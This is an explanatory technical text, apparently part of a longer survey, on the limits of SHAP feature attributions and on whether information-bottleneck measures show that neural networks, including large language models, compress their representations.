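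Many people want explanations they can act on, and SHAP values can mislead them. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's average output is 0, so a person with x = 1, whose output is 2, has a SHAP value of 2. That might suggest raising x further, but 2 is the model's maximum, so any change in x would lower the output.

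Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete, or efficient, if its values add up to the output minus the base value. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the same value as it would from its own function alone.

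The theorem also has conditions on the data and the model. The feature must be able to vary over a continuous range around its current value, and the background data must include values outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. Most neural networks meet these conditions.

A model with one feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose that x = 0, that we care about changes of up to 1 in either direction, and that the only background input is 3. Consider two models:

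- Model A rises steadily from −1 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, then falls to 0 at x = 3.
- Model B falls steadily from 1 at x = −1 to −1 at x = 1, then rises to 0 at x = 3.

Completeness fixes the SHAP value at f(0) − f(3), which is 0 for both models. A small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, but their SHAP values don't show this difference. The same problem occurs with nonzero values. If both models output −c instead of 0 at x = 3, both have a SHAP value of c. Adding features that the models ignore doesn't distinguish them either, because x keeps the same SHAP value by linearity.

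Now suppose that someone uses a rule that turns SHAP values into a guess about whether the output will rise. If the rule answers "rise" for model A with probability p, it must also answer "rise" for model B with probability p. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

No rule that uses only SHAP values to tell two kinds of model behaviour apart can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1, the total you would get by tossing a coin. Sensitivity here is the lowest chance, over all models with the first kind of behaviour, that the rule recognises it, and specificity is the same measure for the second kind.

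The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible models, so it leaves open whether SHAP does better on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight tabular and image datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and used the attributions to predict how the output would respond. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

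The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage. Its rule was to predict that the output would rise with a feature if the SHAP value was above some threshold, and this rule can fail even for a linear model. In the four-point model, x₂ has a SHAP value of −1/4 at (1,0), yet raising x₂ raises the score. A user who knew that the model was linear could correct for SHAP's comparison with the average and calculate the weight exactly. However, the theorem shows that no such correction is always reliable for a network.

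The theorem does not apply to linear models, or to features with only two possible values. It also does not affect the use of SHAP to divide up the difference between an output and the average, since completeness guarantees that the parts add up. Gradients are not subject to the theorem for very small changes, because they measure the slope at the input itself and use no background data. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with the changed feature. For example, a lender can enter a higher income to see whether the decision changes. This answers the question directly, but it takes more runs if several features may change together.

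### The choice and sampling of background data

SHAP values depend on the choice of background data, just as they depend on the choice of a single baseline. These are the values for the four-point model's score of 3/4 at (1,1), with three different backgrounds:

| Background data | Base value | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The three inputs with label 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
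| The two inputs with x₁ = 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

All three rows are correct. The last one gives x₁ nothing because every input in the comparison group also has x₁ = 1.

The background can even reverse the sign of a SHAP value. In the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², a person with x = 0 has an output of 1. If the background has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the SHAP value is +1. If the mean is 1 instead, the SHAP value is 0, and if every background input equals 1, it is −1. In all three cases the model is the same, and raising x slightly would raise this person's output.

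SHAP values can change with the background data, which is a reason to choose data that suits the question and report it along with the values. This instability is a fault only if readers think the values depend on the model and the input alone.

To save computation, analysts often use a random sample of the data as background. The resulting variation in SHAP values is error. For the four-point model, the SHAP value of x₁ at (1,1) is half the difference between 1 and the average of x₁ in the sample. With 100 sampled inputs, the typical error is 0.025, or a tenth of the true value of 0.25. With ten inputs, it is about 0.08, or nearly a third. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. Repeating the calculation with several background samples is more useful because it shows whether the conclusion depends on the sample.

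### Do SHAP values improve people's decisions?

A study can show that people like SHAP plots, or agree with a model more often after seeing them, without showing that the plots improve decisions. Suppose a model gives correct advice for 80 patients out of 100, and doctors follow it 70 per cent of the time without SHAP plots and 90 per cent of the time with them. If the plots raise trust equally in good and bad advice, the doctors will follow 16 more correct recommendations and 4 more wrong ones. Their decisions may well improve overall, but telling them to trust the model more could have had the same effect. A controlled study has to look at correct and incorrect predictions separately to find out whether the plots help doctors judge the advice.

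Kumar and colleagues collected discouraging evidence about how people use SHAP. Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested SHAP with users and found no evidence that it helped them judge whether predictions were correct. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many misunderstood what the SHAP output represented but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

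People may also accept an explanation because it confirms what they already believe. Passi and Jackson (2018) spent time with a company's data science team and described a meeting in which managers judged a model useful from its list of important features alone. The managers were pleased that some highly ranked features matched their intuitions. When other features looked wrong, a data scientist told them that models do not approach data as people do. If people excuse unexpected features this way, the list can hardly count against the model.

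None of these studies settles whether SHAP plots improve clinicians' decisions, and an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) gives a reason not to assume that they do. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model with few features were better at predicting its output. However, they were no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

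## What does the information bottleneck measure?

The information bottleneck measures how many bits a layer's representation T carries about the input X and about the label Y. By this standard, a good representation carries little information about the input beyond what is needed to predict the label. For ordinary networks, the number of bits about the input is often infinite, or the same regardless of the weights, so researchers usually have to change the network or the measure before they can use the method.

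### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The four-point model has four equally likely inputs, so H(X) is 2 bits. The label is 1 a quarter of the time, which gives

H(Y) = 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits

This is less than the 1 bit of a fair coin, because someone who always guesses 0 is usually right.

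Entropy is also the lowest average length that any code can achieve. The model's score is 1/4 for half the inputs, −1/4 for a quarter, and 3/4 for the remaining quarter. If we send "0" for the most common score and "10" and "11" for the other two, the average message has 1.5 digits, which equals the entropy of the score.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

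I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose we learn only x₁. If it is 0, the label is certainly 0. If it is 1, the label could equally well be 0 or 1, which leaves 1 bit. On average half a bit remains, so x₁ carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about the label. The same goes for x₂, but the two features together carry all 0.81 bits, more than the sum of their separate contributions.

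### The bottleneck objective

Anyone who compresses a signal has to decide which details can go, and Tishby and colleagues let a second variable Y settle that. They look for a representation T, computed from X and possibly some randomness, that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The number β is the most bits about the input that we will let T keep in exchange for one bit about the label. At β = 0, the best T is the same for every input. Larger values of β favour a more detailed T.

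For example, suppose three equally common symptoms indicate a disease with probabilities of 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Recording the exact symptom takes 1.58 bits and gives 0.418 bits of information about the disease. Treating the first two symptoms as one takes only 0.92 bits and still gives 0.408. Unless β is above about 70, merging them scores better on the objective.

The general solution works in the same way. Tishby and colleagues showed that the best T satisfies

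p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x), p(y|t)]) / Z(x)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An input tends to go to the value of T whose label probabilities are closest to its own. The right-hand side depends on T as well, so an algorithm has to start from a guess and update it repeatedly. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, note that this is practical only when the variables have finitely many values and known probabilities, or are Gaussian.

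Processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with another (the data processing inequality), so I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y) or I(X;T). A representation T is sufficient if I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y), meaning that it keeps all the information X has about the label. A sufficient representation is minimal if we can compute it from any other sufficient representation. The merged symptoms are not quite sufficient because they lose 0.01 bits of information about the label, but the bottleneck allows such small losses when they reduce I(X;T) enough.

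Plotting the highest possible I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T) gives a trade-off curve that rises and then flattens. The curve depends only on the joint probabilities of inputs and labels, so it is the same for every network trained on the task.

### Layers as successive bottlenecks

Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this to deep networks by treating each layer as a representation of the one before. For layers T₁, T₂ and so on, the data processing inequality gives

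I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

and information about the input can only fall in the same way. Ideally, each layer would discard details of the previous layer without losing anything about the label. We can plot every layer as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical one, and see how far it lies below the best possible curve. This plot is the information plane. Researchers also use it to follow layers through training, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) draws one for the pretraining of a language model with 7 billion parameters.

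Tishby and Zaslavsky wanted compression for a statistical reason. With n training examples, the possible error in estimating I(T;Y) is proportional to K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power of I(X;T). Each extra bit about the input therefore doubles the possible error, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. This is a worst-case bound, so it does not show that a network with less compression will do worse on new data.

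These are the values for the four-point model:

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input | 2 | 0.81 |
| The model's score | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| The decision, 1 if the score is above one half | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| x₁ alone | 1 | 0.31 |

The score loses half a bit of information about the input because it is the same for (0,1) and (1,0). It still carries 0.69 bits that are not needed to determine the label. These bits distinguish (0,0) from the other two inputs with the label 0. The threshold removes them, so the decision is a minimal sufficient representation.

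### Why the information is often infinite or constant

The figure of 1.5 bits depends on the two weights being exactly equal. If w₁ were 0.501 instead of 0.5, the scores for (0,1) and (1,0) would be 0.25 and 0.251. All four inputs would then have different scores, and I(X;T) would rise to 2 bits, even though the model would behave almost exactly as before.

Exact ties like this are rare in a deep network. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, give different activations to different inputs for almost any choice of weights. With n equally likely inputs, I(X;T) is then log₂ n at every layer. For the 4,096 inputs that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used, I(X;T) is 12 bits before, during and after training.

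The problem is worse with continuous inputs. A real number has infinitely many digits, and tanh maps it into a smaller range without losing any of the information in them. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that I(X;T) is infinite for almost all weights if the inputs have a continuous distribution and the network uses one of several common activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid.

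The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can merge inputs and so keep the mutual information I(X;T) finite. But with a finite dataset, it changes only when two inputs merge or separate, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't optimize it.

These results apply to exact activations. Researchers who measure information during training usually round the activations into bins first. With bins of width 0.1, the altered four-point model would return to 1.5 bits. The measured information then depends on the bin width.

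### Trivial representations on the optimal curve

Even when the information is finite, an optimal representation can be uninteresting. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, study the case where the input determines the label, as it does in the four-point model and in most classification datasets. The trade-off curve is then two straight lines. I(T;Y) equals I(X;T) until it reaches H(Y), then stays constant.

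Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether T is the input's label or blank. T then carries half of the label's 0.81 bits, or 0.41 bits, about both the input and the label. No representation with 0.41 bits about the input can carry more about the label, so T lies exactly on the curve. The feature x₁ lies far below the curve, with 1 bit about the input and 0.31 bits about the label. If we judged representations by the curve alone, we would prefer a randomly erased label to a real feature of the input.

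The curve's shape also prevents us from tracing it by varying β. For the four-point data, a constant T is best for any β below 1, and a copy of the label is best for any β above 1. At β = 1, every point on the rising line is equally good. Kolchinsky and colleagues solve this by squaring I(X;T) in the objective.

They tested both versions on MNIST with a noisy layer of two units. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one cluster for each digit, or a single cluster for everything. The squared version also found solutions with intermediate numbers of clusters, but the groupings had no obvious meaning. One solution had a cluster for 1, a cluster for 7 and a cluster for the other eight digits. Repeated runs grouped the digits differently.

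Their last point is that if a network classifies every example correctly, all its layers must carry the full information about the label, H(Y). Later layers can still have less information about the input, as in the four-point model, but they cannot trade accuracy for more compression. All of this holds approximately when the labels are slightly noisy.

### Information that is hard to read out

Mutual information does not change when we relabel the values of a variable. Suppose a different model gave (1,1) the score 1/4 and gave (0,1) and (1,0) the score 3/4. As before, the scores carry 1.5 bits about the input and 0.81 bits about the label, but no single threshold now separates the labels.

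Amjad and Geiger construct similar examples to show that two networks can have identical values on both axes even though one needs a much more complicated rule to reach a decision, or makes mistakes after a tiny change to the input. One of their remedies is to measure the decision instead of the score. With a threshold of one half, the decision carries 0.81 bits about the label under the original scores and 0.31 under the rearranged ones. This measures how useful the output is with a simple rule, but it doesn't detect sensitivity to small changes in the input.

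### Adding noise

Noise makes I(X;T) finite because it hides small differences between activations. Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use. The mutual information then depends on how far apart the representations are relative to the noise, and is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the altered four-point model would hide the difference between 0.25 and 0.251 and return I(X;T) to about 1.5 bits.

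A small amount of noise has little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, a convolutional network misclassified an average of 50 validation images without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and about 2,200 with 0.5. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) applies the same approach to networks trained on data with a hidden trigger.

The result depends on the noise level and describes the noisy network. To use it to explain an existing network without noise, one has to assume that this network works in much the same way as the noisy one. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the two had similar representations when the noise was small. The number of samples needed to estimate the information can grow exponentially with the number of units in the layer.

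### The variational bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, train a network to compress by adding a penalty to its loss. For each input x, an encoder network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution p(t|x), from which the program draws T at random. A decoder network then turns T into label probabilities q(y|t). Training minimises the average of

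−log q(y|t) + β D[p(t|x), r(t)]

where r(t) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Here β multiplies the compression term, so a large β means more compression, the reverse of its effect in the original objective.

Each term uses a bound in place of a quantity that is too hard to compute. The decoder cannot predict labels better than the true probabilities p(y|t), so its average log-probability plus H(Y) is at most I(T;Y). The divergence from r(t) is on average at least I(X;T), because r(t) only approximates the true distribution of T. Minimising the loss therefore pushes I(T;Y) up and I(X;T) down.

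The second bound can be very loose. Suppose there are only two equally likely inputs, and the encoder places them at +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The representation cannot carry more than 1 bit about the input, but the penalty is 3.3 bits.

On MNIST, the method reduced the error rate from 1.38 to 1.13 per cent. It performed best when the bound on I(X;T) was between about 10 and 100 bits, and performance collapsed below log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits. The upper end of that range must overestimate I(X;T) for the training images, since about 16 bits are enough to distinguish them all.

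Amjad and Geiger attribute the success of such methods to the changes that make the objective workable, including the noise, rather than to the bottleneck principle. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that the variational version has done poorly at learning general-purpose representations, and penalises the entropy of T instead. For interpretation, the main limitation of the variational version is that it trains a new network instead of measuring an existing one. However, later work adapts the same noise and penalty to map what mattered in a single decision.

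### Usable information

Another fix is to count only the information that a particular kind of model can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

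Xu and colleagues fix a family V of allowed predictors and define

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label by any predictor in V. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

In the four-point model, let V be the set of all logistic regressions on the score. These regressions can use all 0.81 bits of information about the label in the original scores, but only about 0.02 bits in the rearranged ones. A network could increase the usable information by putting the scores back in order, but by the data processing inequality it could not increase the mutual information. Usable information fits what deep networks do much better than mutual information does, since their layers are supposed to make the label easier to predict.

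Usable information is also easier to estimate, because it takes only two trained models, one with the input and one without (*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, 2021). However, the estimate depends on the choice of model family V, and a family that is too flexible may overfit the data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend this idea by separating what looks random to an observer with limited computation from the structure that observer can learn.

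Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a different replacement based on synergy, the information that features carry only in combination. In the four-point data, the synergy is 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits. They show that their objective avoids the infinite term, but they still estimate it by rounding activations into bins.

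Researchers often measure usable information by training small models, called probes, to predict some property from a layer's activations. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) builds a "functional" information bottleneck from such probes to avoid estimating mutual information. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues trained probes on three vision-language models that answered questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. Probes on the internal layers could recover almost everything about the picture, including objects the question did not mention. Probes on the two output scores for "yes" and "no" recovered mainly things that affected the answer, such as blur. Probes on more of the output scores could also recover the sphere's size and material.

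A successful probe shows that information is available in a layer, but not that the model uses it. It is also unclear whether the sphere's material is surplus information, since the user's next question might be about it. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model must serve many purposes that nobody specifies in advance, which leaves open what the target variable Y should be.

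## Do networks compress their representations, and do they generalise better for it?

Many networks compress their representations by some measure, but those that compress more do not reliably generalise better. Whether a network seems to compress depends heavily on its activation function and on how researchers calculate information from its activations.

### Fitting, then compression

The dispute began with *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on an artificial task with 12 binary digits as input and a label of 0 or 1. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To get a finite value for the information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

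In the information plane, the layers first gained information about both the input and the label during a short fitting phase. I(X;T) then fell during a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression explains why deep networks generalise, or do well on inputs outside the training set. They attributed the compression to the random changes that stochastic gradient descent keeps making to the weights after the training error has become small. But compression did not always help in their experiments. When a network trained on only 5 per cent of the data, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

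### How binning produces compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested these claims and concluded that none of them holds in general. They first ran the original code and reproduced both phases. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU and sorted the activations into 100 bins between the lowest and highest values. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator that places a small Gaussian around each activation instead of using bins.

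A single hidden unit is enough to explain the difference. Suppose its input x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its activation is tanh(wx) or the ReLU of wx. The bin T depends only on x, so I(X;T) is simply the entropy of the bin. These are the values in bits when every bin has a width of 1/15, which gives tanh its 30 bins:

| Weight w | tanh unit | ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
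| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, the tanh activations stay near zero and occupy only a few bins. At w = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30. With larger weights, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so the bin carries little more information than the sign of x, which is 1 bit. A ReLU unit puts all negative inputs in one bin, but the positive ones spread over more bins as the weight grows.

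Training usually starts with small weights and makes them larger, which moves a tanh unit down its column of the table, so its binned information rises and then falls. The activations themselves lose no information, and the true information is infinite in every row of that column. Saxe and colleagues compare binning to adding noise after the network has done its calculation. Neither the bins nor the noise affects that calculation.

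Binning can also give different numbers of bits for networks that compute the same function. With w₁ changed to 0.501, the four-point model's score has 1.5 bits when the bins are 0.1 wide. If one layer multiplied the score by 1,000 and the next divided it by 1,000, the four scores in between would fall into four different bins, giving 2 bits. If the first layer divided by 10 and the next multiplied by 10, three of the scores in between would share a bin, giving 0.81 bits. The final scores would be the same in all three cases, so the three networks would generalise equally well.

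### Compression and generalisation come apart

Saxe and colleagues also studied deep linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly by assuming a noise level. These networks did not compress. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe two of them that followed the same path in the information plane but generalised very differently. They also describe a tanh network that compressed but did much worse on new data than on its training data.

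Random training steps did not explain the compression either. Saxe and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step and so involves no random sampling. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks still did not compress.

Saxe and colleagues found partial support for the bottleneck theory when they gave a network some inputs that were relevant to the task and others that were not. Information about the irrelevant inputs fell during training, as the theory would suggest, but it fell while the network was fitting the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. Meanwhile, the total information about the input, I(X;T), could still rise. Because I(X;T) combines information about relevant and irrelevant inputs, it can hide the loss of irrelevant information, which is the change that should matter for generalisation.

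Goldfeld and colleagues worked out that the binned estimates had been measuring clustering. In networks with noise added to every unit, they found that I(X;T) fell because the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together until the noise blurred them. Binning responds to the same clustering in ordinary networks, because activations that lie close together share a bin. If the activations for the 4,096 inputs of the artificial task contracted into two tight clusters of equal size, the binned figure could fall from 12 bits to 1 without any loss of information, because every input could still have its own activation.

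Clustering is a real change in the network and may well make the classes easier to separate. However, it is a change in the distances between activations, and mutual information does not depend on those distances.

### Better estimates, conflicting results

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated the information incorrectly. Better estimators did not settle the dispute. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted the estimate to the activations as they changed during training. They found compression even with activation functions that do not level off at both ends as tanh does. The amount of compression varied with the activation function and the random initial weights, so a single training run could be misleading. Penalising large weights increased compression and prevented overfitting.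 Only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation.

*Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in the convolutional or fully connected layers of standard convolutional networks, even with tanh activations.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided having to estimate the information by making rounding part of the network. Their networks stored each activation in only a few bits, so the activations had finitely many possible values and the information could be calculated exactly for a given dataset. Hidden layers had a fitting phase with both tanh and ReLU. Only the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, and no hidden layer did with ReLU, although the output layer showed both fitting and compression. Wide layers did not compress even at low precision, because they had enough possible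 activation patterns to keep every input distinct.

Other researchers measure compression geometrically rather than in bits. In *Learning to Compress*, Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024) use local rank, which counts the directions in which a small change to the input appreciably changes a layer's output. The four-point model's score has a local rank of 1, because raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves it unchanged. In a network trained on MNIST and another trained on artificial data, local rank dropped in every layer late in training. This supports the idea of a late phase in which representations become simpler. Patel and Shwartz Ziv argue that mutual information also falls, but derive the connection only for Gaussian data.

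The 2023 review *To Compress or Not to Compress* describes the results on compression as inconsistent, which is unsurprising given how many measures are in use. It lists some studies in which compression accompanied generalisation and others in which networks generalised without compression.

### Two theoretical replies

The experiments leave open whether compression would help if it did occur. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues addressed this question in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) by proving an upper bound on the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data. The bound grows with the information a layer keeps about the input beyond what the label accounts for. Controlling that information is therefore one way to control the gap, though they do not present it as the only way.

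An upper bound fits the experiments better than the original theory does, because it allows for networks that generalise well without compressing, as the ReLU networks did. But it sets no limit when the information is infinite, so it cannot explain why an ordinary network without noise or rounding generalises.

Westphal and colleagues instead replace I(X;T) with a complexity term based on synergy. It averages how much information about the network's output is in each feature alone and in all the other features together, with extra weight on correct predictions. This term fell during training with all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, whereas the binned I(X;T) fell only with tanh. They found a similar fall in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers.

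However, the new term involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so it gives a single path for the whole network rather than one for each layer. If the term falls, this suggests that correct predictions depend less on any one feature, but it does not show the original claim that a layer has discarded information about the input.

### Networks with binary activations

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) studied networks in which each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. A layer of d units then has at most 2^d patterns, so I(X;T) is finite. Without noise, the input determines the pattern, so I(X;T) is the entropy of the patterns. They estimated this entropy by counting how often each pattern occurred in held-out inputs.

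Counting works only if there are many more inputs than patterns. Suppose a layer has 20 units that behave like independent coin tosses. The true entropy is 20 bits, but among 1,000 inputs nearly every pattern will occur just once. The estimate will be close to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and would be about the same for 30 units or 300. In a test with simulated bits and 1,000 samples, the estimates became too low at seven or eight units and then levelled off at about 10 bits.

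By this reasoning, the roughly 800 held-out inputs of the artificial task are enough for layers of up to seven units, and the 10,000 MNIST test images are enough for layers of up to ten. Earlier studies often went far beyond these limits. One used 60,000 images to analyse binary layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible patterns. The limit for the artificial task is partly avoidable because only 4,096 inputs exist. A program could count the patterns over all of them and get an exact answer for a layer of any width.

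Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 networks (125 configurations, three runs each) for 3,000 passes through the training data. They used the artificial task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. To measure compression, they compared a layer's highest information during training with its average over the last 50 passes. In most configurations, it fell by at least a quarter. Stronger weight decay often made the drop larger, most clearly on the artificial task and CIFAR-10.

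In one MNIST network with an accuracy of 96.8 per cent, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits. This suggests that it used about one pattern for each digit, which is close to the ideal in bottleneck theory. In a FashionMNIST network, the last hidden layer lost information and then regained it until it had as much as the previous layer. At that point it was probably only relabelling the previous layer's patterns, so the network might have worked as well without it.

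These results are weaker evidence for a separate compression phase than the figure of a quarter suggests. In the networks whose paths Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the information was highest after the first pass through the data. A binary network with random weights produces nearly random patterns, so its entropy starts high and there is no initial rise. Their measure also counts any fall from the maximum, even if the information is rising again when training ends.

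They next checked whether networks with less information in a layer were more accurate on held-out data. These are rank correlations between I(X;T) in the last hidden layer and accuracy, for some of the 14 groups of networks. A negative value means that more compressed networks tended to be more accurate.

| Dataset | Type of network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One wide layer, then narrow ones | −0.76 |
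| MNIST | Convolutional (LeNet-5) | −0.57 |
| MNIST | Narrow in the middle ("hourglass") | 0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Small, fully connected | 0.77 |
| FashionMNIST | With a narrow layer ("bottleneck") | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional (LeNet-5) | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, other layer widths | 0.49 |
| Artificial task | Small, fully connected | 0.55 |

More compressed networks did significantly better in four of the 14 groups and significantly worse in eight, with no clear relationship in the other two. Some of the cases where they did worse were to be expected, because the hourglass and bottleneck networks had a layer of 2 to 10 units. A layer of two binary units has only four patterns, too few to tell ten classes apart, so later layers will have little information and the network will be inaccurate.

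Nothnagel and Geiger explain more generally that a layer can lose information by dropping either irrelevant details or details the task requires. Strong weight decay can cause the second kind of loss by preventing the network from fitting the data. I(X;T) falls in both cases, so we cannot use it alone to predict whether performance will be better or worse.

The study covers only small networks and their narrowest layers. Better estimators might extend it to slightly wider layers, but Nothnagel and Geiger do not think any current estimator could handle modern networks.

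### Compression during the training of language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, in *Learning is Forgetting*, use a different kind of estimate to study language models with billions of parameters. Their soft-entropy estimator works as follows:

1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Choose 100 reference directions at random and measure how closely the vector points along each of them.
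3. Turn these similarities into 100 shares that add up to 1.
4. Average the shares over all the tokens in the sample and take the entropy of the result.

A program finds the information about the input by repeating the last step for each token separately and subtracting the average of those entropies from the overall entropy. Suppose there are two reference directions and two equally common tokens, one with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with shares of 0.1 and 0.9. The overall shares are then equal, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each token's shares have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the activations carry 0.53 bits of information about the token. Conklin and colleagues divide the result by its maximum and average it over the model's layers.

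For the output, they group the activations by the next token instead of the current one. They repeat the analysis with two, three and four tokens of context on each side. Most of their results use 10,000 samples of web text.

Conklin and colleagues tracked how the information changed during training, using copies of the OLMo2 language models that the developers had saved along the way and published. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, information about both input and output rose at first. Information about the input then slowly fell, starting around when the loss began to level off. With longer contexts, information about the output fell too, perhaps because the text before a word and the text after it are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. The two phases also appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model when the researchers used 50 reference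 directions instead of 100, and when they used two other sources of text.

The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase, but then oscillated and moved slowly away from the line that Conklin and colleagues treat as optimal. They suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress a given amount of data well. But the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters went through both phases, while the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information at the end of training. Pythia's developers trained all sizes on the same data, less than 8 per cent of what OLMo2 received, so the larger model's training may have ended too early for it to reach the second phase. If so, the second phase depends on the amount of training relative to a model's size, and a small model can compress a small dataset.

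In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) also report both phases in language models. However, the two phases are largely built into their training objective, which first rewards information about the input and then gradually shifts weight to information about the output.

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks. These are the rank correlations, using single tokens as the context:

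| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 |
| Output information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The ratio predicts performance better than either of its two parts, as expected if good models keep mainly what helps them to predict. The last row measures how well the activations distinguish answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. This measure predicts performance better than the ratio, so which information a model keeps may matter more than how efficiently it compresses. The ratio was almost uncorrelated (0.07) with performance on a test of following precise instructions.

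### Are the models optimally compressed?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces models that approach optimal compression. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the measured information rises and falls.

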